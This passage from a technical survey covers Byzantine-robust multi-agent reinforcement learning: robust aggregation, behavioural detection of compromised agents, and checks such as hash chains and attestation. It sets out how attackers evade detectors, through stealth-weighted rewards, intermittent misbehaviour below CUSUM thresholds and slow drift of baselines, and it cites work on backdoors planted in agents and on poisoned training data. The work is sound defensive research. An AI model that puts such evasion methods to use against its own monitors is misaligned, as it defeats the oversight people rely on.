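where the last term equals 1 if the tie-break would favour $y$, and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions, the chosen action moves by at most $2w(K-n')/(K-2n')$ when $n' < K/2$ agents are bad. Here $w$ is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the original choice. With five groups and two bad agents, this allows a shift of $6w$.

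In the experiments, the vote restored the full reward of 500 in Cart Pole under the Normalized attack, and it still worked with 40% of the agents malicious. The theorem doesn't explain these results, because five groups can guarantee an action against at most two malicious agents, even when the vote is unanimous, and the experiments had nine or more. Covering nine would take about 19 groups, which would leave fewer than two agents in each and little reason to learn together. The aggregation rule inside each group must account for much of the robustness, since the vote still failed when the groups used plain averaging.

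Voting also leaves each policy with less training data, because it learns from only one group's experience. The deployed agent needs more computing because it has to run every policy at each step.

### Reducing the noise before filtering

Robust rules work better when the honest reports are close together. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) bases its algorithm, Robust Fed-Q, on this. In its setting, $M$ nodes learn about the same environment and build a shared table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A share $\varepsilon$ of the nodes may send anything.

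The server first sends out its current table $Q_k$, which the nodes keep fixed for a whole period. For every state and action, each node samples $H$ next states $s'_1, \dots, s'_H$ and computes an averaged target,

$$d_i(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} \max_{a'} Q_k(s'_j, a') .$$

The server then combines the targets using a median of means. It divides the nodes into buckets, averages the targets within each bucket, and takes the median of those averages. If six nodes form the buckets (1.0, 1.1), (0.9, 1.0) and (1.2, −20), the averages are 1.05, 0.95 and −9.4, and the result is 0.95. Averaging reduces the noise, and the median excludes the bad node's bucket, including the honest node in it. As long as fewer than half of the buckets contain a bad node, the result stays within the range of the honest averages. The server then moves each entry of its table part of the way towards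 the result.

After $T$ samples per node for each state and action, the largest error in the table is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}}\left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{MT}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{T}} \right).$$

The first term is the error that remains when every node is honest. The second is the error that the bad nodes add, and it also shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Longer sampling brings the honest targets closer together, so a false target must be closer to them to go unnoticed. The number of communication rounds grows only with the logarithm of $MT$.

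The proof requires fewer than one node in 16 to be bad, a much stricter limit than one half. The simulation didn't meet that condition, since 10% of its nodes were bad. It also used at most 1,000 nodes, while the proof's formula gives about 1,450 buckets for those settings. The algorithm still kept the error small, while plain averaging did not. But each bad node added 10,000 to numbers that could not exceed 2, so the false values were easy to filter out.

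*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, October 2026) replaces the median of means with a form of trimmed mean. This reduces the error added by bad nodes from roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 1,000 nodes the old error exceeds the ordinary sampling error once two nodes are bad, while the new error exceeds it only once about 32 are bad.

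They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. The proof uses two environments whose average rewards differ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$. The bad nodes can shift their reports so that the server receives data with the same distribution in both environments. Any estimate the server makes will then be wrong by about that amount in at least one of them, with probability at least 1/4.

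The October paper also uses more realistic data. Each node follows a single run through the environment, so it visits some situations rarely, and its successive samples depend on one another. The error grows with $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the share of time a node spends on the state and action it visits least. If that share is 1%, the error is ten times what the formula would give without this factor.

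The nodes also do not all have to visit every situation, but most of the nodes that visit a given situation must be honest. If only three robots ever enter the cold store and two of them are compromised, seventeen honest robots elsewhere cannot correct what the fleet learns about it. Both papers cover tabular methods, not neural networks, and assume that all nodes face the same environment and rewards.

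### Networks without a server

Without a server, each node has to filter what its neighbours send. The standard method is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013. Each node discards up to $F$ of its neighbours' values that are above its own, starting with the largest, and up to $F$ of those below, starting with the smallest. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

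This protects the node from up to $F$ bad neighbours, but it can also filter out information from honest nodes elsewhere in the network. Suppose the twenty warehouse robots form a ring, and each exchanges parameters with the two nearest robots on each side. Two robots at opposite points of the ring are bad. The nine honest robots on one side hold the value 0, and the nine on the other side hold 1. Each bad robot sends 0 to the first group and 1 to the second.

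An honest robot next to a bad one then receives only one value from the other group. With $F=1$, it discards that value as an extreme, so the two groups never agree, even though no honest robot has more than one bad neighbour.

The network therefore needs enough links between its parts. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement if the graph is $(2F+1)$-robust and no honest node has more than $F$ bad neighbours. For $F=1$, the condition requires a 3-robust graph. The ring is not 3-robust, because when it is cut into two halves, no robot has more than two neighbours in the other half.

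Many robust algorithms for networked reinforcement learning rely on this condition, as Lee and Panagou (2026) note in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Checking it is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large networks. Nodes can also agree on a wrong answer. Neighbours may discard different values, so some nodes influence the result more than others, and a false value inside the accepted range still adds a bias. Existing methods are therefore proved only to come near the result that the network would reach without an attack.

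Lee and Panagou recover that result exactly, but against a weaker attacker, who can alter up to $F$ transmissions per step and controls no agent. Each agent forwards its neighbours' messages, so a receiver gets several copies of the same parameters by different routes. If at least $r$ routes of one or two links connect two agents, the receiver accepts a message only when $r-F$ copies match. With $r > 2F$, the attacker cannot forge that many. For $F=1$, three routes and two matching copies are enough. The condition on the graph can be checked quickly. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to value tables.

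The method stops an attacker who tampers with the links, but it does little against a compromised node. If robot 7 sends the same false parameters to all its neighbours, every copy matches and the neighbours accept them.

### When honest nodes have different rewards

When each agent sees only its own reward, as in the networked learning of Zhang and colleagues, a robust method should learn the average reward of the honest agents. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee this if even one agent may be bad. The result concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy, and it holds even when every agent can communicate with every other.

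The proof compares two runs that look identical. Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. In the first run agent 1 is bad, so the honest agents' average reward is 3. In the second run agent 4 is bad, so the average is 2. The bad agent follows the algorithm in both runs, so agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages and must reach the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of the runs.

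A second theorem shows that if up to $f$ agents may be bad, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $|\mathcal N| - f$ of the $|\mathcal N|$ honest agents have any weight in a weighted average. In a fleet of twenty with two bad robots and $f=2$, the rewards of two of the eighteen honest robots may have no weight. Under trimming, these are likely to be the robots with unusual jobs, such as the one in the cold store.

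The theorem rules out an exact answer but doesn't predict a disaster, since the bad agent in the first proof does no damage. The possible error depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If those rewards are all the same, the theorem no longer rules out an exact answer.

Hairi and colleagues also tested several rules on ten agents, two of them malicious, in a task where the team has to cover a set of landmarks. Trimming worked best overall. Under an attack designed against it, its error was close to that of plain averaging without an attack. With Krum, the honest agents agreed closely on poor estimates, so an operator who watched only for disagreement would have missed the problem. The proof for Hairi and colleagues' own trimming algorithm covers value functions with a single parameter, whereas the test used 40 features. The proof guarantees that the agents will agree in the single-parameter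 case, but the value they agree on may never settle.

### Policies that expect a bad teammate

All these methods filter messages, so they don't protect against a teammate that behaves badly in the shared environment. The policies themselves have to be trained to cope with such a teammate. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a team in which any one agent may be secretly marked as bad at the start of each training episode. An adversarial policy that is learning to hurt the team then chooses the marked agent's actions.

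The other agents aren't told which teammate is bad. Each one uses its own history of observations and actions to estimate the probability that each teammate is bad, and its policy takes this estimate as an input. During training, the algorithm has access to the correct answer and uses it to improve the agents' estimates. An agent can then cooperate with teammates that are probably good and rely less on one that is probably bad. Earlier methods trained a single cautious policy for all cases, which can make agents cooperate too little with good teammates.

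Li and colleagues tested the method in a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft II battle. In all three, a team using the method came close to the highest reward possible under attack, even against an attacker trained to defeat it. It did about as well as a team that was told which agent was bad. When no agent was bad, it cooperated as well as ordinary teams. Averaged over several kinds of attack, its reward was about 6% higher than that of other methods in the first two tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

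The StarCraft team had four fighters against three, so it could lose one to the attacker and still fight on equal terms. In the battle that Lin and colleagues used, the sides were equal from the start. The method also assumes that there is at most one attacker and that it is malicious for the whole episode. Its main theoretical advantage over the cautious policies holds only as time goes to infinity, when the agents' estimates have settled on the truth, and a compromised robot can do damage well before then, for example by blocking an aisle in the first minute.

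An aggregation rule cannot repair that damage either. Robot 7 can park across the aisle while sending good parameters, and it has already moved by the time anyone can filter its next update. The other robots then compute their gradients honestly from what happens in the blocked aisle. Those gradients are similar to one another, so a median or trimmed mean will keep them. Hairi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that bad agents act as their policies prescribe and lie only in their messages.

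## Detecting a compromised agent from its behaviour

Nearby robots can observe a blocked aisle, which a filter on robot 7's updates cannot catch. A robot that has learned how robot 7 normally drives can compare each movement with a prediction and raise an alarm if the differences accumulate. Unlike a fall in the team's shared reward, the alarm identifies a particular agent. This method needs no access to that agent's machine, and it works whether the attacker controls the agent's actions or only alters its observations.

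### Predicting a teammate's next action

*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) trains recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, to predict an agent's next actions from the whole team's recent observations and actions. This requires collecting all that data in one place. Kazari and colleagues removed that requirement in 2023 with a detector in which each agent predicts its teammates' actions from its own observations. It handles only actions from a fixed list, such as "move left" or "attack". *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the method to continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to each joint.

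Suppose agent $i$ watches agent $j$. At each step, a recurrent network takes in agent $i$'s observations so far and outputs a Gaussian distribution over agent $j$'s next action. The mean $\mu_t$ is the most likely action, and the covariance $\Sigma_t$ describes how far, and in which directions, the action normally varies. After the team has finished training, the network learns from attack-free runs by raising the probability of the actions agent $j$ took.

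Once agent $j$ has taken its action $a_t$, agent $i$ computes a normality score,

$$z_t = \log \frac{f(a_t)}{\max_x f(x)} = -\tfrac12 (a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t),$$

where $f$ is the predicted density. The score is 0 if the action matches the prediction exactly and falls as the action moves away from it. Dividing by the highest density allows for the network's confidence. Without that step, a perfectly normal action would score badly whenever the situation was hard to predict.

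If the prediction is right, rescaling the deviation $a_t-\mu_t$ by the covariance gives $d$ independent standard normal numbers, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. The sum of their squares has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so the score, which is minus half that sum, has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$. Both stay the same at every step, even though the predictions change with the situation. Detecting an attack then becomes the simpler problem of detecting a shift in the score's mean.

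For this, Kazari and colleagues use CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that dates from 1954. The observer keeps two running sums,

$$c^+_t = \max\Big\{0,\; c^+_{t-1} + \frac{z_t - m}{\sigma} - w\Big\}, \qquad c^-_t = \max\Big\{0,\; c^-_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\Big\},$$

with $m=-d/2$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{d/2}$. Both start at zero, and the observer raises an alarm when either one passes a threshold. The slack $w$ is a small amount subtracted at every step, so that ordinary fluctuations die away and only a lasting shift builds up.

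For a walking robot with two joints in each leg, $d=4$, and the scores should average −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41. In this example, the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 10. If an attack pushes every score to −6, each step adds $(-2+6)/1.41-0.5 = 2.33$ to $c^-$. The sum is 9.31 after four steps and 11.64 after five, so the alarm comes on the fifth step. If a gentler attack holds every score at −2.6, each step contributes $0.42-0.5=-0.08$, and the sum stays at zero however long the attack lasts. Real scores fluctuate, so the sums of both healthy and compromised robots would sometimes rise by chance.

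The other sum, $c^+$, detects behaviour that is too regular. An agent that always takes exactly the predicted action scores 0 at each step and triggers the alarm on the eleventh.

The score depends on how far an action is from the prediction, but not on the direction. When $d=4$, every action at a rescaled distance of 2 scores −2. An attacker who knew the prediction could pick the most harmful of these actions at every step without moving either sum. Using several observers makes this harder, because each makes its own prediction and the attacker has to find an action at the right distance from all of them.

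### What the detector caught

Kazari and colleagues tested the 2025 detector in four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together. In Tag, three agents chase a fourth, and in World Comm, four agents chase a fifth across a map with forests to hide in. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball across the screen. For each task, they ran 500 episodes without an attack and 500 with each kind of attack, always against a single agent.

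The most damaging attack used a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. A subtler attack shifted the victim's intended action slightly in the direction that lowered its estimated value. The table gives the team's average reward and the detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

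| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, most damaging attack | AUC | Reward, small changes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 | 0.996 | −42.7 | 0.674 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 | 0.993 | 90.4 | 0.653 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 | 0.995 | 34.7 | 0.884 |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 | 0.999 | 215.1 | 0.581 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very little impact can escape the detector. The Pistonball results support this, since the small changes there reduced the team's reward by only 6%. The Multiwalker and Tag results support it less well, because in both the small changes did almost a third as much damage as the worst attack, and the detector did little better than guessing.

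At a very low false-alarm rate, the detector caught the most damaging attack in fewer than five steps on average, in episodes of 25 to 200 steps. That average excludes attacked episodes in which it raised no alarm. The detector also worked with two compromised agents at once, since it scores each agent separately. In Multiwalker and Pistonball, it identified both victims of the most damaging attack with an AUC of at least 0.997.

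Detection depends heavily on the choice of slack. When the victim in Multiwalker acted at random, the AUC was 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 but only 0.55 with a slack of 1. With no slack, the AUC against the most damaging attack fell from 0.99 to 0.79. Kazari and colleagues varied the slack between some tasks, from 0.05 in Pistonball to 0.75 in Tag. Operators have to choose the value before they know which attack they will face.

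The detector also has to model how the dimensions of an action vary together. A walking robot coordinates its joints, and random actions break that coordination even if each joint stays within its usual range. In Multiwalker, a version that treated the dimensions as independent scored 0.73 against random actions, compared with 0.99 for the full version. In Tag, the independent version performed close to chance.

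Monitoring an agent's own observations is a less reliable way to detect a compromised teammate than monitoring the teammate's actions. Kazari and colleagues adapted an earlier method in which each healthy agent looks for anomalies in its own observations. Its AUC was at most 0.61 in the two tasks where they tested it, and it could not identify which agent was compromised.

### When the predictions themselves are wrong

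A single Gaussian has one peak, but normal behaviour may have several. Suppose robot 7 meets a pallet and passes it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If an observer can't tell which way it will go, the mean of the predicted distribution is straight ahead, so driving into the pallet gets the best possible score for that step. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in such cases and suggest a central detector with access to more observations.

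They also checked that normal scores had the expected average. In Multiwalker it was −2.010, where the theory predicts −2, and the other tasks came equally close. This is only weak evidence that the distribution is Gaussian, because training widens or narrows the predicted distribution until the average squared deviation fits the data. The average score would come out near $-d/2$ even if the true distribution had two peaks. The check is a better test of whether the running sums are centred correctly than of whether the detector can tell a harmful action from a normal one.

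The warehouse robots keep learning while they work, so their behaviour changes even without an attack. The predictors in both papers learned from fixed policies. In the warehouse, such predictors would cause more and more false alarms as the robots' behaviour changed. Retraining them on recent runs would fix this, but if robot 7 was compromised during those runs, the predictors would learn its bad driving as normal.

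The number of predictors is a smaller problem. If each of the twenty robots used a separate network to watch each of the others, the fleet would need 380 networks. Kazari and colleagues found that all observers of an agent can share one network without losing accuracy, which would reduce the number to twenty. This works only if the observers have similar kinds of observations.

The fleet also needs a rule for deciding when alarms from individual robots are enough to flag a teammate as compromised. In those tests, one alarm from any teammate was enough. In a real fleet, that would let a compromised robot get a healthy one flagged by raising a false alarm. Requiring alarms from at least two robots prevents this if only one is compromised, but then a fault that only one neighbour can observe goes unflagged.

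### Attackers who know the detector

The attacks in the table ignored the detector. In 2023, Kazari and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every observer's predictions and alarm threshold. This attacker wants to reduce the team's reward as much as possible while keeping its expected score above the threshold for every observer. They turned the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by giving the attacker the reward

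$$-R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i z^i_t ,$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $z^i_t$ is the score that observer $i$ computes. A larger weight $\lambda_i$ makes the attacker more cautious.

In two StarCraft battles and a chase task, the attack policies that were hardest to detect stayed close to the victim's normal policy and did less harm. There was no such trade-off in a foraging task, where five agents collect four food items on an eight-by-eight grid. One attack there did as much damage as the most harmful attack that was not designed to evade the detector, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time.

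Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another, or the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins the result. For example, if two robots have to lift a heavy parcel at the same moment, a robot that is always one step late will spoil every lift, even though each of its movements looks normal. Better predictions could help with the first problem, but the second is harder because the harmful action may be one that a healthy agent often takes.

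The 2023 paper also proves that the best attack in the simplified problem does at least as much damage as any attack that meets the original conditions. In principle, this gives defenders an upper limit on the harm from attacks they can't expect to detect. To calculate that limit, however, they must find the best attack, and training may find only a good one.

The 2025 tests show signs of this difficulty. The attacker could read the observers' scores and lost reward whenever the scores moved away from their normal average, in either direction. Kazari and colleagues trained two versions of the attacker for each task, the second with more weight on stealth. The detector still did well, with AUCs between 0.876 and 0.992. But in Multiwalker, the version with twice the weight on stealth was easier to detect (0.954) than the other (0.929). A well-optimised attacker would not have become easier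 to detect when stealth was given more weight, so these results probably understate what a skilled attacker could do.

An attacker can also mix good behaviour with bad. *DART* (2026) describes a reputation system for teams of language-model agents, tested with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones that began their attack in round 30. Two of the attackers kept doing some honest work, which lowered their average anomaly score over recent rounds and delayed their quarantine.

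CUSUM has a similar weakness. In the example with $d=4$, a bad step with a score of −6 adds 2.33 to the sum, and a normal step with a score of −2 subtracts 0.5. If robot 7 misbehaves at every fourth step, the sum still grows, but the alarm comes only at step 41. If it misbehaves in fewer than about 18% of its steps, evenly spread, the sum doesn't build up. A smaller slack would catch rarer misbehaviour but cause more false alarms. Rare attacks can still be effective. In the StarCraft experiments of Liu and colleagues, attacking in a quarter of the steps was enough to make the team lose most of its battles.

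The contest also depends on who knows the environment better. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study a single agent whose sensor data an attacker replaces with a simulation. The attacker has built the simulation by watching the real system. The agent has already learned an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each state and action, it averages the deviation

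$$\hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it received, $s'$ the next state it observed, and $\hat V(s')$ the estimated value of that state. If the estimates were perfect and nobody interfered, the average would tend to zero.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the agent's estimates. Without an attack, the average deviation ends up no larger than $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. Under an attack, it is at least $\Phi-(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, where $\Phi$ is the smallest shift in value that the errors in the attacker's simulation cause. A threshold at $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ is therefore guaranteed to separate the two cases only if

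$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the guarantee holds only if the simulation is wrong by more than 1.9 in value for every state and action. If it is exactly right for even one of them, the guarantee no longer applies, although the detector may still notice errors elsewhere. Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the time the agent has spent learning must grow in proportion to the time the attacker has spent watching.

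These limits apply to particular detectors, but *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that two different situations can produce identical public records under a hidden attack.

### Looking for the odd one out

A detector can compare agents with one another instead of learning each agent's normal behaviour in advance. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested this on simulated traffic lights, with one agent at each intersection of a grid of 25 or 100 intersections. The agents had learned which neighbours' information to use from moment to moment. The detector works after a run has ended, so it cannot stop an attack in its first minutes.

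The detector first sorts all the agents' observations into eight groups. For each agent, it then builds a "policy graph", in which each node is a pair of an observation group and an action, and the arrows show how often one pair follows another. A traffic light that adapts to the queues produces a varied graph, while a light that an attacker has fixed on a single phase produces a very small one. The detector summarises each graph as a list of numbers and adds statistics such as the agent's average reward and how often it repeats its most common action.

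At each step, the communication policy gives a probability of using each link to a neighbour. The detector also measures how far these probabilities are from a default of 0.2. The Isolation Forest algorithm then searches the combined measurements for outliers. It repeatedly splits the agents into groups at random and treats an agent as suspicious if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

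Murimi tested four attacks with 10%, 20% and 30% of the agents compromised. Averaged over all of these tests, the detector's AUC was 0.581 with 25 agents and 0.727 with 100, but it varied widely by attack. With 100 agents, the detector did well against traffic lights stuck on one phase (0.905) and lights that attackers had coordinated (0.889). It did poorly against inverted queue readings (0.571) and random sensor noise (0.541), where a simple check for unusual observations did better (0.628 and 0.607).

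The larger grid probably helped because it gave the detector more healthy agents to compare with. On the small grid, a 10% attack involves only two or three lights, and healthy intersections at the edge may already differ a lot from those in the centre. A simpler baseline that checks the consistency of messages averaged 0.632 on the small grid over three attacks, while the combined detector averaged 0.612 over the same three. Murimi didn't test the baseline against random noise.

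The communication evidence alone was misleading. Its AUC was 0.467 on the small grid and 0.340 on the large one, so healthy agents often looked more suspicious than compromised ones. Adding it to the policy graphs still raised the large-grid AUC slightly, from 0.701 to 0.727. Flagging the agents with the lowest reward did no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every case.

An operator also needs a cut-off for flagging agents, and Murimi set it using the true share of compromised agents. With ten compromised agents among 100, the detector flagged the ten most suspicious. In its best cases, seven or eight of those ten were compromised. Real operators don't know how many agents are compromised. If only one were compromised and they still flagged ten, at least nine of the alarms would be false. This problem doesn't affect the averages above, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off,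 but it does affect any estimate of how useful the alarms would be. Cutting the flagged agents' communication links also did not reliably improve traffic.

### Teams of language models

Agents built on language models act mostly through text, and a harmful message can look as ordinary as a helpful one. Two 2026 papers look for other signs of compromise. Their experiments use teams of trained language models and do not involve reinforcement learning.

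Xu, Tan and colleagues (*When Agents Go Rogue*, 2026) examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. They take the final layer's activations at the end of each response in runs without an attack, scale them to the same length and average them into a "normal" pattern. About 50 such runs are enough. During operation, their system measures how far the direction of each agent's activations differs from this pattern and flags the agent if the difference passes a threshold.

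The attacks hid false information in prompts, tool outputs or the agents' memories. Across five test settings, the detector had an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. The best competing method, which analyses who sends what to whom, averaged 0.72 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and did much worse when each worked at its own pace. The new detector lost little accuracy when agents worked at their own pace because it examines each agent separately.

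The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer models over the internet don't usually provide. Xu and colleagues propose it for open models that an organisation runs itself. In teams that work in rounds, the system also keeps updating the normal pattern with data from agents it has not flagged. This improves accuracy, but an attacker that changes its behaviour slowly enough might shift the normal pattern towards its own behaviour. Xu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

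Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, score each agent's contribution to the team's final answer. A separate language model reads every message with the receiver's reply, and records 1 if the receiver built on the message, 0 if it made little use of it and −1 if it contradicted it. The calculation then runs backwards. Agents whose last answer matches the team's answer start with a score of 1, and the others with −1. An earlier contribution gets the average, over its receivers, of the recorded value times the receiver's score:

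$$S(C_i) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j} g_{ij}\, S(C_j),$$

where $k_i$ is the number of receivers and $g_{ij}$ is the recorded value for receiver $j$. The system averages each agent's scores over all rounds and flags an agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5.

Suppose one of five agents argues for a wrong answer and the other four reject it. The attacker's score is −1 and the others' scores are 1, so the attacker differs from its teammates by 2 on average, while each honest agent differs by only 0.5. But if the attacker persuades three of the four, the one honest agent that held out is now the one that differs by 2, and the system flags it instead. The method therefore relies on most agents resisting the attack.

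In the tests they usually did resist, and the system identified the attackers with over 90% accuracy on average. Accuracy fell to 81% or 82% against attackers who knew the scoring method and the team's layout, and who sometimes gave correct answers to avoid detection. Detection is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 1.3 to 1.7 cut the detection rate from 96% to 47%, while the lower setting blocked some useful messages. One possible reason for the drop is that if two of five agents are malicious and behave alike, neither can differ from the others by more than 1.5 on average, so a threshold of 1.7 misses both.

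### Why half the alarms may be false

A detector that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms if compromised nodes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 nodes are compromised, and a detector flags 95% of the compromised nodes and 1% of the healthy ones. It flags 95 compromised nodes and 99 healthy ones, so only 49% of its alarms are correct.

| Share of nodes infected | Share of alarms that are right |
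|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Most experiments resemble the top rows. The 2025 tests by Kazari and colleagues used equal numbers of attacked and normal episodes for each attack, and Lischke and colleagues trained their comparison detectors on data that was about half anomalous. Xu and colleagues compromised up to 40% of the agents in their main tests and reported false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. If only 1% of agents were compromised, 12% to 19% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

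Frequent checks also increase the number of false alarms. If the operators check each of the warehouse's twenty robots once per run, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of runs without an attack will produce at least one alarm. At a hundred runs a day, the operators would get around twenty false alarms, and they might soon stop investigating alarms.

For 90% of alarms to be correct when 1% of nodes are infected, the detector could wrongly flag only about one healthy node in a thousand. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over all cut-offs, including many that no operator would use. A test with 500 normal episodes is too small to confirm it, because a detector with that error rate would have only about a 40% chance of raising any false alarms in the test.

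A node that fails two independent checks is much more likely to be infected than one that fails a single check. In the example with 1% infected, about 99% of the nodes that fail two independent checks are infected. Repeating the same check on the same robot rarely gives evidence nearly as strong, because the same harmless cause can make the robot fail each time. For example, the robot that serves the cold store may drive unusually every day. A robot is less likely to fail a check on different evidence, such as its software or the records it submits, for the same harmless reason.

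## Checking the machine and the work it submits

The cold-store robot should run the same software as the other nineteen robots and compute its updates in the same way, no matter how oddly it drives. Operators can check the software and the computation without watching the robot drive. Neither check replaces the other, because malware may leave the updates correct, and a contributor can submit false results from a machine without malware.

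### Evidence from the machine

Computers keep logs of logins, new programs and network connections. An intruder with administrator rights can rewrite these logs, so operators should send a copy of each entry to another machine straight away. The intruder can't alter copies already sent, but can make the compromised machine send false entries from then on, or none.

A hash chain lets operators detect changes to old log entries. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, which is a fingerprint like the INTELLECT-2 checksums. If someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Operators have to store the newest hash elsewhere, because an intruder could otherwise rebuild the whole chain.

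*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes such a chain for reinforcement learning. The chain records every step in the environment and every update, with the hash of the checkpoint before and after each update. If the hash after robot 7's round 340 differed from the hash before round 341, something other than a recorded update must have changed the robot's parameters in between. The mismatch would also help the operators date the compromise. The chain doesn't prove that the program writing the log recorded what actually happened.

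Operators can also compare the hashes of installed programs with a list of approved versions, and look for unfamiliar processes, scheduled tasks and access keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders collected credentials, arranged to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. Such a search can find these kinds of activity. A matching hash proves that the file on disk is approved, but some malware runs only in memory. The search also runs on the suspect machine, where malware may falsify the results.

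A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A plain checksum shows only that the file matches the checksum. In INTELLECT-2, a worker discarded any checkpoint that failed this check and tried the next version. But Jaghouar and colleagues report that workers received the correct checksum through the same relay servers as the checkpoint. An intruder who controlled a relay could have replaced both, unless the workers also checked a signature.

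Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a hidden behaviour in a capable agent. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique needs no retraining. Such an edit changes the checkpoint's checksum, so a worker that verifies a signed checkpoint will reject it. But if the attacker made the edit before the trainers signed the checkpoint, the signature will be valid.

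Signed checkpoints also work when the trainer sends only the changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of a language model's weights stay the same from one training step to the next, at the precision that workers use. Their method sends the other 1%, and each worker rebuilds the checkpoint bit for bit, so its checksum should match the trainer's.

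Remote attestation moves part of the inspection into hardware. A security chip holds a register $r$ that software can extend but not set freely. As the machine starts, it hashes each component $c$ before running it, and the chip updates the register:

$$r \leftarrow H\big(r \,\Vert\, H(c)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A remote verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with $r$, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares $r$ with the value for approved software. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer.

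Attestation proves which software the machine loaded, provided that the chip and its key are sound, but not what happened afterwards. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program, as attackers did with Ray, may leave the register unchanged.

Attestation also doesn't cover the training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) shows that attackers can plant hard-to-detect backdoors in agents by controlling a fraction of the recorded interactions used to train them, or by hiding instructions in web pages that end up in the data. Every machine in such a training run could pass attestation, because the approved code is working correctly on poisoned data.

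### Files that run code when loaded

A model file is mostly a large table of numbers, but an attacker can put malware in the file or its metadata that runs when someone loads the model, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that poisoned datasets can also trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

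In a distributed training system, a poisoned checkpoint could infect every worker that loads it. An engineer who copies robot 7's latest checkpoint to a clean workstation and opens it there may also compromise that workstation. Examining the file on a disconnected machine that holds no credentials is safer. File formats that can store only numbers remove much of the danger. Operators should take the same care with any old checkpoint they plan to restore.

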